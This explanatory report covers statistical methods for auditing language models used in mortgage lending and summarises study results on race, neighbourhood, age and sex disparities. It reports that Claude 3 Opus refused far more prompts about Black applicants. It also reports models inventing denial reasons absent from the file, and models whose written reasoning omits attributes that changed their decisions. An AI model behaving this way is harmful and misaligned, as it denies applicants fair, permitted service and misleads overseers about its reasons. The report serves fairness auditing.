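The model denies 60 files only as Black and 30 only as white, so the gap is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points. The other 910 files get the same decision both times and contribute nothing to the gap. McNemar's test therefore looks only at the 90 decisions that changed, and measures how far they depart from an even split:

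χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

Here b and c are the two counts of changed decisions. If the signal made no difference, χ² would exceed 3.84 5% of the time and reach 10 about 0.2% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. The model denied 20% of the files when the applicant was presented as Black and 17% of the same files when the applicant was presented as white. An ordinary two-proportion test, which ignores the pairing, gives z = 1.7 for those rates, so the difference isn't significant. Differences between files add noise to that test, and pairing removes it.

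Tripathy and Buckmann tested Gemma-3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, each with one Black name and one white name. The model's decision differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 approved only under the white name and 10 only under the Black name. With so few changes, an exact version of McNemar's test is better than the formula above, and it gives p = 0.83. The 95% interval for the gap in approval rates runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so the data rule out an average gap of one point for files like these and this prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann also report parity for two other open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

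### Telling an effect from noise

Now suppose the model denies 45 files only when the applicant is presented as Black and another 45 only when the applicant is presented as white. The gap in denial rates and McNemar's statistic are both zero, but 9% of files still get a different decision when the group changes.

Two different kinds of assistant could produce this result. One ignores race but answers borderline files more or less at random. If it approves a file with probability p, two runs of the identical prompt will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p = 0.5. So 180 such files among the 1,000 would produce about 90 changes. The other assistant always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but it penalizes Black applicants on some files and white applicants on others. It treats 90 applicants differently because of race, but these effects cancel out in the average.

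To separate the effect of race from random variation, the tester has to rerun identical prompts. If running the white version twice changes about 90 decisions, as many as changing the applicant's race did, there is no sign that race matters. If it changes only 10, race probably caused most of the 90 changes.

Testers often reduce noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Some noise can remain, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room triage, ran 500 identical prompts twice at that setting. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), demographic swaps changed 2.2% of decisions on average across 11 models, less than the 5% the study allowed for noise.

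Noise can also hide a real gap. If random answers add 100 changes in each direction to the original 60 and 30, the gap is still 3 points, but χ² falls to 900/290, or 3.1, and is no longer significant. Running each version several times and averaging the answers reduces this noise.

Even a rerun may be too weak a baseline, because a model can react to wording changes unrelated to race or sex. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed 14.9% of a model's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. In a second experiment, they edited the gender or the writing style of 100 patient descriptions and tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The edits had significantly more effect than rerunning the prompt in 14 combinations, but significantly more than a paraphrase in only 2 of those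 14. They recommend comparing the swap with a paraphrase that alters about as much text, since larger rewrites change more answers.

This baseline matters more for the number of changed decisions than for the gap, because harmless rewording can change many decisions but there is no obvious reason for it to keep favouring white applicants. Yang, Levy and colleagues illustrate this with short biographies that a model had to classify as a professor's or a nurse's. For one model, swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, and this shift was far too consistent to be chance.

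### Interest rates, scores and several versions at once

An approval decision is yes or no, but an interest rate or the logit margin M can change slightly without changing that decision. For these outputs, the tester can subtract one version's result from the other's for each pair and apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences.

Suppose that for eight files, the Black version's interest rate minus the white version's is +40, +30, +25, +20, +15, +5, −10 and 0 basis points. The tester drops the zero and ranks the rest by size, ignoring the sign, so that 5 gets rank 1 and 40 gets rank 7. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 26, and the one negative difference has rank 2. If the signal had no effect, each sum would average 14, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 4.7% of the time. Counting only the signs, six against one, gives a higher p-value of 12.5% because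 it discards the useful information in the sizes.

The test doesn't measure the size of the gap. Because it drops pairs with no difference, it can give a tiny p-value even when the signal affects only a few files in a hundred. The tester should also report the average difference (16 basis points here) and the share of files that changed.

Regression is more convenient when each loan has more than two versions. Bowen and colleagues use:

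y = β₁ × credit score + β₂ × Black + φ + error

Here y is the decision or the interest rate, and "Black" is 1 for versions that describe a Black applicant. The term φ is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each loan that accounts for everything its versions share. With one Black and one white version of each loan, β₂ is the average difference within pairs. The tester can also add a term such as Black × credit score to see whether the gap depends on the applicant's finances. Answers about the same loan aren't independent, so the standard errors should be clustered by loan.

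### GPT-4 Turbo and 1,000 mortgage applications

Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 applications for 30-year mortgages from the 2022 HMDA data. They wrote six versions of each, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). In the prompt, they stated the applicant's race outright, along with income, the loan amount, the two ratios, the property's value and the state. They asked the model for a yes or no and for one of 15 interest rates between 3% and 10%. They ran the main experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024.

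GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower when applications were labeled Black than when they were labeled white (87% against 96%, after rounding), and the interest rates it recommended were 35 basis points higher. The standard errors are 0.5 points and about 1 basis point, so both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The approval-rate ratio is about 0.91, above the four-fifths benchmark of 0.8, even though the versions differed only in the word after "Race:".

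The gaps were larger for riskier applications. At a credit score of 654, the estimated gaps were 13.3 points in approval and 47 basis points in interest rate. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost the Black applicant about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years. At a score of 790, the fitted approval gap was under 3 points. The experiment weighted its three credit scores equally, so a lender whose applicants mostly have high scores would see an average approval gap smaller than 8.5 points.

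Part of this pattern comes from measuring approvals in percentage points. The model approved nearly all strong applications in either version, which left little room for a gap. Bowen and colleagues also ran a logistic regression, which compares odds. The odds of approval when the applicant was identified as Black were about 0.3 times the odds when the applicant was identified as white, and that ratio showed no clear dependence on the debt-to-income or loan-to-value ratio. Applicants still experience the gap in percentage points. The interest-rate gap also widened for riskier loans.

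A second experiment added Asian and Hispanic versions and a version that left race out. This makes it possible to see whether the gap comes from a penalty for one group or a bonus for another:

| Stated race or ethnicity | Approval rate compared with no stated race | Interest rate compared with no stated race |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −7.7 points | +30 basis points |
| Hispanic | −1.2 points | +12 basis points |
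| Asian | −0.1 points (not significant) | −6 basis points |
| White | +0.8 points | −5 basis points |

Most of the Black–white gap is a penalty for Black applicants. A test with only two versions could not have shown this.

Three months later, Bowen and colleagues repeated the main experiment with the same model and settings. The gaps had grown to 13.5 points and 44 basis points. That increase is far too large to be sampling error, so something in the company's system had probably changed. A lender that rents a model over the internet can't assume that last quarter's test results still apply.

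### Eight models, including one that refused

The third experiment gave the same prompts to eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI:

| Model | Approved as white | Approved as Black | Approval gap | Interest-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 31.9 points | 47 basis points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 8.3 points | 37 basis points |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | not significant | 9 basis points |
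| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 1.1 points | 19 basis points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 9.8 points | 24 basis points |
| Llama 3 (two models) | 99–100% | 99–100% | none or not significant | 7 and 24 basis points |

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, including the models with no detectable gap in approvals. A model that approves everyone can't show an approval gap, so a tester who looked only at approval decisions would have cleared both Llama models. Larger and newer models were not reliably fairer. Opus had a much bigger approval gap than the smaller Sonnet, and GPT-4 Turbo had a bigger one than the older GPT-4.

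Opus also refused many requests, answering nearly all the prompts about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants, even after up to ten attempts at each. Its refusals often contained an objection to including race as a factor, but this objection almost never appeared when the stated race was white.

The 9.8-point gap covers only the prompts that Opus answered. If we count refusals as denials, about 84% of the white versions and 55% of the Black versions were approved, a gap of about 29 points. A lender might send the refused files to a loan officer, who could approve them, but the delays would still fall almost entirely on one group, so an audit should report refusal rates separately for each group. Some testers prevent refusals by forcing the model to choose from a list of permitted answers. This gives cleaner data but hides refusals that the deployed assistant would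 make.

### Converting a gap into credit-score points

It is hard to judge whether 8.5 percentage points is a lot when models differ so much in how many loans they approve. Bowen and colleagues therefore convert each gap into a "credit score equivalent", the drop in credit score that would hurt an applicant as much as the change of race:

credit score equivalent = (effect of race / effect of one standard deviation of credit score) × 61

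The three assigned credit scores have a standard deviation of 61 points. For GPT-4 Turbo, a one-standard-deviation change in score changes the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so the approval gap of 8.5 percentage points is equivalent to (8.5/4.3) × 61, or about 120 credit-score points. The interest-rate gap is equivalent to about 30 points. The averages across the models are 52 points for approvals and about 22 for interest rates.

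The conversion makes the effect easy to picture, but it depends as much on how the model responds to credit scores as on how it responds to race. Sonnet's gap of 1.1 points converts to roughly 75 credit-score points because the score barely affected its output. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a gap nearly 30 times as large, but that gap converts to only about 67 credit-score points.

The conversion also depends on which slope is used. The 4.3 figure averages over both races. Among the white versions alone, one standard deviation of credit score changed GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate by only 1.9 points, which would put the equivalent above 270 credit-score points, well beyond the range the experiment covered. "About 120 points" is a fair summary of a large effect, but not a precise measurement. An audit that uses this conversion should also report the original gap.

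### Names, cities, age and sex

Lenders are unlikely to tell an assistant the applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo with weaker signals of race. In one experiment, they replaced the line about race with names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. Applications with Black names had an approval rate 1.3 percentage points lower and interest rates 10 basis points higher than those with white names. These gaps are 15% and 29% as large as the gaps when race was stated.

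Another experiment signaled race through the applicant's city, using the cities with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents among those in the state with more than 50,000 people. Interest rates were 6 basis points higher for the cities with more Black residents, and the approval gap of 0.3 points was not significant. The signal is weak in much of the country. Georgia's two cities are Stonecrest, which is 92% Black, and Alpharetta, which is 10% Black, while Montana's are Great Falls, at 1.2%, and Bozeman, at 0.6%. Averaging over all the states therefore understates the effect of a clear signal.

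The other two experiments stated the applicant's age or sex instead of race. GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and recommended interest rates 17 basis points higher. The rate gap between 50-year-olds and 30-year-olds was 4 basis points. Women were approved 0.5 percentage points more often than men, at rates 0.5 basis points lower, but neither difference was significant. The standard errors were small enough to rule out an approval penalty for women of more than a fraction of a percentage point. These results are decent evidence about one prompt and one model, but few other lending audits have looked at sex or age.

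### Five open models and the effect of a fuller file

Cook and Kazinnik tested five models that anyone can download and run, using 197 simulated applicants with finances modelled on real mortgage applications. A short prompt gave only the applicant's race and credit score. A longer one added income, the loan amount and the two ratios, and made clear that the loan was a mortgage. They also ran both prompts with a university in place of race, either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University (BYU), which has very few Black students.

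The table shows how much more interest, in basis points, each model recommended on average for the Black applicant or the Howard graduate. Negative numbers mean the model favoured that applicant.

| Model | Race, short prompt | Race, longer prompt | University, short prompt | University, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 42 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 27 | 1 |
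| Command R | −97 | 23 | −13 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 24 | 12 |

Command R gave Black applicants rates almost one percentage point lower on the short prompt but 0.23 percentage points higher on the longer one. A tester who used only the short prompt would have got the direction of the difference wrong for any lender that gives the model a normal applicant file.

More financial detail generally reduced the disparities. The average absolute gap for stated race fell from 40 basis points to 18. A plausible reason is that models rely more on race to judge risk when they have little other information. But the gap grew for Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+, so lenders can't count on more financial detail to fix the problem.

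The average can also hide how many applicants the signal affects. On the longer prompt with stated race, Command R+ had an average gap of only 16 basis points, but it gave 42% of applicants a different rate when their stated race changed. Cook and Kazinnik ran the models without randomness, so these differences don't come from random variation between runs. Some could still be reactions to a changed word rather than to race, because the study did not compare the swaps with paraphrases.

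The direction of Mistral's racial gap depended on the outcome measured and on the prompt. On the short prompt with low credit scores, the model recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants but was also more confident about approving them. The direction of the average rate gap also changed with the role that the prompt assigned. Mistral recommended rates 31 basis points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants when its role was "white loan officer", but 37 basis points lower when its role was "Black loan officer". With the longer prompt, the rates for Black applicants were higher in both roles, by 14 and 7 basis points.

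Cook and Kazinnik cite a study of human mortgage lending that found a gap of about 6.5 basis points after adjusting for similar financial variables. Four of the five models showed larger gaps on the longer prompt with stated race. The comparison is loose, because the human gap was measured among real borrowers and the models' gaps in an experiment, but it suggests that the models' disparities were not trivial.

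All the models in these two studies date from 2023 or 2024, and lenders now have much newer ones. The results show that general-purpose models could discriminate in a lending task and that matched pairs could detect it, but not how large the gap is in a model released this year. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, report that the format of the test now matters about as much as the applicant's name. Both earlier studies also found ways to shrink the gaps, by adding "use no bias" to the prompt or by adjusting the model's internal state.

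### What a name or a university signals besides race

Swapping an applicant's name identifies the effect of the name. This may differ from the effect of race if the model associates the name with other things besides race.

Changing an applicant's university from Howard to BYU changes more than the applicant's implied race. BYU belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and nearly all its students are members. It is also in Utah, while Howard is in Washington, DC. A model's preference for BYU graduates could therefore reflect race, religion, region or associations with graduates' earnings and debts. Cook and Kazinnik found that the two universities' names activated Mistral's internal representation of race, which supports their choice of signal but doesn't rule out the other associations. A tester could learn more by using several universities for each racial group, including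 mostly white ones with no religious affiliation.

Names have the same difficulty. A distinctively Black first name can also suggest the applicant's age or social class. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that people who have such names, or who live in cities with large Black populations, may differ in ways that affect the risk of a loan. Their prompts already included the credit score, income and the two ratios, so a name would add less information about risk. Even if a name did help predict risk, a lender that charged more based on first names would be using a proxy for race.

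Distinctive names are also unrepresentative. Many Black applicants have names that nobody would identify as Black, so testing with distinctive names reveals little about how the assistant treats them. Stating race avoids the ambiguity of names, but it is unrealistic and can trigger refusals like those of Opus. Auditors can state race to test whether the model will use it when given it, and use names to test whether the model picks up the kind of clue that a real file contains.

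The number of names matters as well as the number of loans. Suppose approval rates vary from name to name with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, even within one race. With ten names for each race, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.9 points, no matter how many loans the tester runs. A gap of 1.3 points could easily come from the choice of names alone. The tester should use many names, report the results for each, and swap white names for other white names to measure how much the name matters when race stays the same.

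A model may still infer an applicant's group from a file without a name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which models made racially biased decisions based on dialect alone, and other work in which nine open models could detect demographic identity from the writing in résumés without names. An applicant's letter in a credit file could contain the same clues. To test for this, the tester has to rewrite the letter in another dialect without changing its facts, which is much harder than changing a name.

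## Testing neighbourhood effects and the reasons given for denial

An assistant can deny two groups at the same rate and still give one of them vaguer or less accurate reasons. A matched-pair test can detect this because the tester can compare both the decisions and the reasons for denial across versions of the same file. Agarwal and colleagues made this comparison for mortgages, changing the neighbourhood instead of the applicant's name or stated race.

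### What a lender must tell the applicant

US lenders must explain their denials under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The explanation must be specific and give the principal reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score, according to the wording in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

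*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the rule, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, without leaving out a principal one. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. A lender also can't give "incomplete application" as the reason if it had enough information to decide.

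These rules matter because the reasons tell applicants what to fix. An applicant who learns that the problem was a debt-to-income ratio of 48% can pay off a car loan and apply again, but one who is told only "other" doesn't know what to fix or dispute. A wrong reason may be worse, since the applicant could spend a year repairing a credit record that didn't affect the decision.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on how the notice rules apply to complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the regulation itself still applies. From January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers the data that AI used to deny them a loan (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The advocacy group Better Markets complains that new federal AI guidance for national banks does not address unexplained denials (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance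 for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

Mortgage lenders must report their reasons for denial to the government as well as to the applicant. The CFPB's *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)* allows up to four of the nine denial reason codes per application, and a lender that chooses "Other" must explain the reason in text. An auditor can use these records to compare a model's reasons with the lender's for the same application.

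### Moving an application to another neighbourhood

Agarwal and colleagues began with conventional home-purchase applications that real lenders had denied in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. They selected applications for homes in census tracts (neighbourhood-sized statistical areas) where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. They matched each home's tract with one in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% white and less than 20% Hispanic, choosing the tract with the closest income relative to the metropolitan area. They dropped the application if these relative incomes differed by more than 10%.

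This produced 8,373 pairs. In each pair, the original application kept its own tract's figures and the other version used those of the white tract. The prompts differed only in the two lines giving the tract's relative income and its percentage of minority residents.

For each model, Agarwal and colleagues ran a separate test on each of the 15 combinations of five states and three minority groups. With 15 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 54%, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/15. For example, if the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.03, it falls below 0.05 × 10/15 = 0.033, so that result and the nine before it count as significant. On average, the method keeps the share of false alarms among the significant results to 5% or less.

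The table gives the results for the basic prompt, which has no instruction to avoid bias. The average gap is the denial rate for the minority-tract versions minus the rate for the white-tract versions. The last two columns show one of the 15 combinations, Hispanic tracts in New York.

| Model | Average gap | Significant gaps (of 15) | New York, Hispanic tract: denied | Same files, white tract: denied |
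|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 15 | 54.7% | 34.0% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 11 | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 2 | 20.9% | 20.9% |

The largest significant gap was 20.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B in that New York group. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of the same model with extra training on finance, still had the disparity. In the three models with clear effects, the gaps were generally larger for Black and Hispanic tracts than for Asian ones.

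The averages weight every combination equally, so the 44 pairs from Black tracts in California count as much as the 1,690 pairs from Hispanic tracts there. Weighting by the number of pairs lowers Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to about 10.4 points.

### Different reasons for the same applicant

To compare reasons, Agarwal and colleagues used only the pairs in which a model denied both versions of an application. Each comparison therefore concerns a single applicant, but this restriction leaves out every applicant whose decision changed with the neighbourhood. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it excludes more than a third of Llama-3.1-8B's denials of the original applications.

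In most combinations, the minority-tract version got significantly more reason codes. This happened in 8 of the 15 combinations for Qwen2.5-7B, 12 for Mistral-7B, 13 for Llama-Open-Finance-8B and 14 for Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was usually a fraction of one code. It was largest for Mistral, which gave applications in New York's Hispanic tracts an average of 3.47 codes, compared with 2.56 for the same applications in white tracts. Mistral denied both versions of these applications at the same rate, so an audit of decisions alone would have missed the difference.

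The next table counts the combinations in which a model cited a code significantly more often for the minority-tract version:

| Reason code | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | 13 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Insufficient cash | 0 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Credit history | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Unverifiable information | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
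| Incomplete application | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Collateral, the property that secures the loan, showed the most widespread disparity. It was a stated reason in 39.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's denials for Hispanic tracts in New York and 25.4% of its denials for the matched white tracts. The loan-to-value ratio, the only direct measure of collateral in the prompt, was identical in both versions.

The most striking differences were in how often the models gave "Other" as the reason for denial. In the same New York group, Mistral cited it for 51.3% of the minority-tract versions and 7.7% of the white-tract versions. Mistral denied so few of these applications that the comparison includes at most 78 pairs, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance. In California's Hispanic tracts, the figures were 23.1% and 2.6%. The models returned only the code, without the explanation a real lender would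 have to add.

Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history for 52.6% of denials in Georgia's Black tracts and 45.9% in the matched white tracts, although the prompt contained no credit information. The seven-point disparity is a problem, but the model also invented credit problems for nearly half of the applicants it refused in white tracts. A lender that checked only for equal treatment could close the gap with a model that still invented credit problems, as long as it did so equally often in both groups of tracts.

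Qwen similarly cited "incomplete application" in 78.1% of denials for Black tracts in Illinois, against 66.7% for the matched white tracts, despite having made a decision on the information supplied. In the same group, it cited the debt-to-income ratio, which was in the prompt, slightly less often for minority tracts (78.4% against 83.3%). Qwen also averaged between 4.5 and 6.0 codes per denial, more than the HMDA form allows. A lender would have to discard some, and its choice could widen or narrow the disparity.

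Human lenders' reasons for denial also vary with race, but not in quite the same way as the models'. *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don't explain racial disparities* (Horowitz, Ky and Starling, 2024) compared denied applicants with similar finances in the confidential HMDA data for 2018 to 2021. Lenders cited collateral 14% less often for Black applicants and 6% less often for Latino applicants than for white ones, while the models tended to do the opposite. But lenders cited "Other" more often, by 10% for Black applicants and 21% for Latino applicants. More than a quarter of their explanations for that code contained terms associated with uninformative stock phrases about not granting credit on the terms requested. The comparison with the models is loose because Horowitz and colleagues studied the applicant's own race, while Agarwal and colleagues varied the neighbourhood.

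### Comparing the model's reasons with the lender's

Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the models gave the same reasons as the lenders that had denied the applications. They used Jaccard similarity, which measures the overlap between two lists:

J = (number of codes on both lists) / (number of codes on at least one list)

Suppose the lender cited only collateral, and the model cited collateral, debt-to-income ratio and insufficient cash. One reason is on both lists and three are on at least one, so J = 1/3. J is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they have no reasons in common.

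The average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 across the models and combinations. This agreement is weak, but much of the weakness comes from the number of codes the models gave. In the data that Horowitz and colleagues studied, about 85% of denials had a single reason. Against a single reason, a model that gives three codes can't score above 0.33, and one that gives five can't score above 0.20. Qwen, which gave the most codes, had the lowest scores. A low score can therefore mean that the model missed the lender's reason or that it gave that reason along with several others. An audit should report separately how often the model included the lender's reason and what share of the model's codes the lender had also given.

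Missing information also limits the score. The prompt had direct evidence for only two of the codes, debt-to-income ratio and collateral. Horowitz and colleagues found that lenders cited these in 14.1% and 22.8% of denials, so at most 37% of denials cited either one. If the audited applications were similar, then for most denials the models could match the lender's reason only by citing something that wasn't in the prompt, so a very high score would have been suspicious.

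For every model except Qwen, the minority-tract version matched the lender slightly less well than the white-tract version. The average differences were between 0.008 and 0.023 and were significant in 8 to 10 of the 15 combinations. Adding a code raises the score if the lender gave that code and otherwise lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The drop therefore suggests that the lender had not given most of the extra codes for minority tracts, as Agarwal and colleagues conclude. Since lenders typically chose one code out of nine, most extra codes would differ from the lender's even if a model picked them at random.

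### How the test may overstate the effect

The prompt stated the tract's minority percentage outright. A real file might contain only an address, which is a weaker signal. When Bowen and colleagues varied only the applicant's city, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was too small to be statistically significant.

The tract's relative income changed along with its minority percentage, so part of the effect could come from income. The matching keeps the income difference small, but a third version that changed only the minority percentage would isolate its effect. A swap between two white tracts would also show how sensitive the models are to ordinary changes in these numbers. Random sensitivity is unlikely to explain Llama-3.1-8B's gap, though, because the gap went in the same direction in all 15 combinations.

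The prompt also lacked a credit score, savings and employment history. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more heavily on the neighbourhood because they had little other information. Cook and Kazinnik's results give this explanation some support, since adding financial detail shrank most of the gaps they measured, though it enlarged others.

The prompt format could also matter. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers that separate the instructions from the user's message, and the markers differ between model families. Agarwal and colleagues used one generic set for all four models, but Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen had each learned a different set. Every answer still followed the requested layout, so the models could do the task, but their denial rates might change with the markers they were trained on.

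The choice of files probably has a larger effect. Real lenders had denied every application in the sample, so it contains few of the strong files that a model would approve in any neighbourhood. The average gap across all of a lender's applicants would therefore probably be smaller. All the original applications also came from minority tracts, and matching failed more often for some groups than for others. About 53% of the eligible applications from Hispanic tracts in Texas had no suitable white tract to match with.

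The four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and lenders are more likely to use larger ones. Tripathy and Buckmann found no gap by applicant name in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3, but their experiment also used a different signal and prompt. The difference in results therefore doesn't prove that larger models are fairer, or that neighbourhoods matter more than names.

A lender shouldn't treat the 20.6-point figure as an estimate for its own assistant. The evidence is stronger that a model can have a large gap in its reasons and almost none in its decisions, because Mistral showed both on the same applications and prompt.

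### Can a neighbourhood carry legitimate information?

A mortgage lender has a good reason to consider location, because it may have to sell the house if the borrower defaults. Suppose the borrower still owes $240,000 on a $300,000 house when local prices fall by 25%. The house then sells for $225,000 before costs, and the lender loses money.

The appraisal already reflects current local prices, however, so the loan-to-value ratio includes much of this information. The ratio doesn't show where prices are heading or how quickly the house would sell, but the minority percentage doesn't measure these either. It may be correlated with them in some cities, but a model that relies on that correlation is using the neighbourhood's racial make-up as a proxy. US fair-lending law has long been concerned with this practice, which is known as redlining when a lender avoids minority neighbourhoods.

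The models' collateral codes are also hard to defend on these grounds. Horowitz and colleagues explain that lenders typically deny a loan for insufficient collateral after a low appraisal or an inspection that finds physical problems. Both depend on the particular house, and the prompt contained no inspection report or sign of a low appraisal.

A lender that considers local market conditions relevant can include them in the prompt, for example the change in house prices over the past two years and the average time to sell. The tester can then hold those figures constant and change only the minority percentage. If a gap remains, differences in the local housing market can't justify it.

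### Whether the stated reasons drove the decision

A stated reason is faithful if it describes something that actually influenced the answer. Regulation B requires much the same of lenders, but a language model can easily produce a plausible reason that isn't faithful. In Agarwal and colleagues' format, the model wrote its decision on the first line and the reason codes on the second. Because language models generate text in order, the written codes could not have influenced the decision.

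Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might seem to solve the problem. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this on 2,500 synthetic loan applications with seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Their automated method works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision.
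2. A language model edits each application to create one version with the attribute and one without it.
3. The tested model decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. McNemar's test checks whether the changed decisions favour one version.
5. Another model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute in the pairs where the decision changed. If it does so in at most 30% of them, the influence counts as unstated.

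The loan task produced these unstated influences:

| Attribute | Models affected | Difference in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Five | 1.5 to 2.8 points in favour of women |
| English proficiency | Three | 2.1 to 4.8 points in favour of proficient applicants |
| Formal writing | Two | 3.3 to 4.4 points in favour of formal applications |
| Race or ethnicity | Two | 2.0 to 6.0 points in favour of minorities |
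| Religion | One | 3.7 points in favour of minority religions |

In the religion test, Claude Sonnet 4's stated reasons included religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, the applications differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. The stated reason for rejecting one was the debt-to-income ratio, and the stated reason for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A denial letter based on that reasoning would cite a real number from the file, so an auditor comparing the two would find nothing wrong.

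Race and sex influenced decisions in favour of minorities and women, whereas minority neighbourhoods and Black applicants generally did worse in the mortgage audits. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that flaws in the edited applications may partly explain why minorities and women were favoured. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes, but some odd combinations remained, including an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. Some unstated influences may also be legitimate, and the user has to judge which ones are.

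The method can also miss influences. It counts an attribute as stated even if the reasoning mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this, in one case calling an applicant's demographics "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model can write that about an attribute that did change its decision. When Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model 40 hidden biases, their method detected 34.

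AlMarri et al. checked models' reasons using SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each fact in a file contributes to a prediction. It repeatedly replaces facts with typical values and records how the prediction changes. They applied it to 250 loans, using about 440 model calls per loan. They also asked each model whether a given feature, such as income, would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. The models' answers often differed from the SHAP estimates. Those questions were about features in general, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the explanation for any particular loan was wrong.

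A lender can avoid some of these problems by having a conventional model make the decision and using a language model only to put the reasons into words, but the language model can still misstate them. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter language model the four main factors behind a conventional model's risk score, each marked as raising or lowering the risk. In the one case they audited, the text described three factors as raising the applicant's risk when they had lowered it. Larger models may do better. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking the text after it is written, because careful instructions in the prompt did not prevent the error.

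If a model makes the credit decision itself, a tester can check a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. For example, if the model denies an application and cites a debt-to-income ratio of 48%, the tester can lower the ratio to 36% and resubmit the file with nothing else changed. Suppose the tester does this for 200 such denials in each of two groups, and the change leads to approval for 150 applicants (75%) in group A but only 110 (55%) in group B. The two-proportion test gives z = 4.2. Group B applicants who fixed the problem cited in their denial letter would be less likely to get the loan than group A applicants who did the same.

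If the applicant is still denied after the change, that does not prove the reason was false, because the applicant may have a second problem serious enough to cause a denial on its own. Group B might simply have more applicants like that. But if the ratio counted against the applicant, lowering it should at least raise the margin M.

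## How the construction of a test changes its result

Two audits of the same model can disagree because they use different questions. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of how language models treat people by race and sex, mostly in hiring. Two found that the models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two found mixed results. Even audits of the same model, GPT-3.5, reached different conclusions.

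### Rating, deciding and ranking

A tester can ask a model to rate applicants one at a time, to approve or deny each one, or to rank several side by side. Lukk varied this choice in an experiment on requests for charitable aid, using 14 models and names typical of different groups. On average, the models rated Asian claimants 0.05 points higher than white claimants on a scale from 1 to 5, but placed them 0.067 positions lower when ranking requests side by side, or one place lower in every 15 rankings. Black claimants gained 0.09 points in the ratings, with no clear effect in the rankings.

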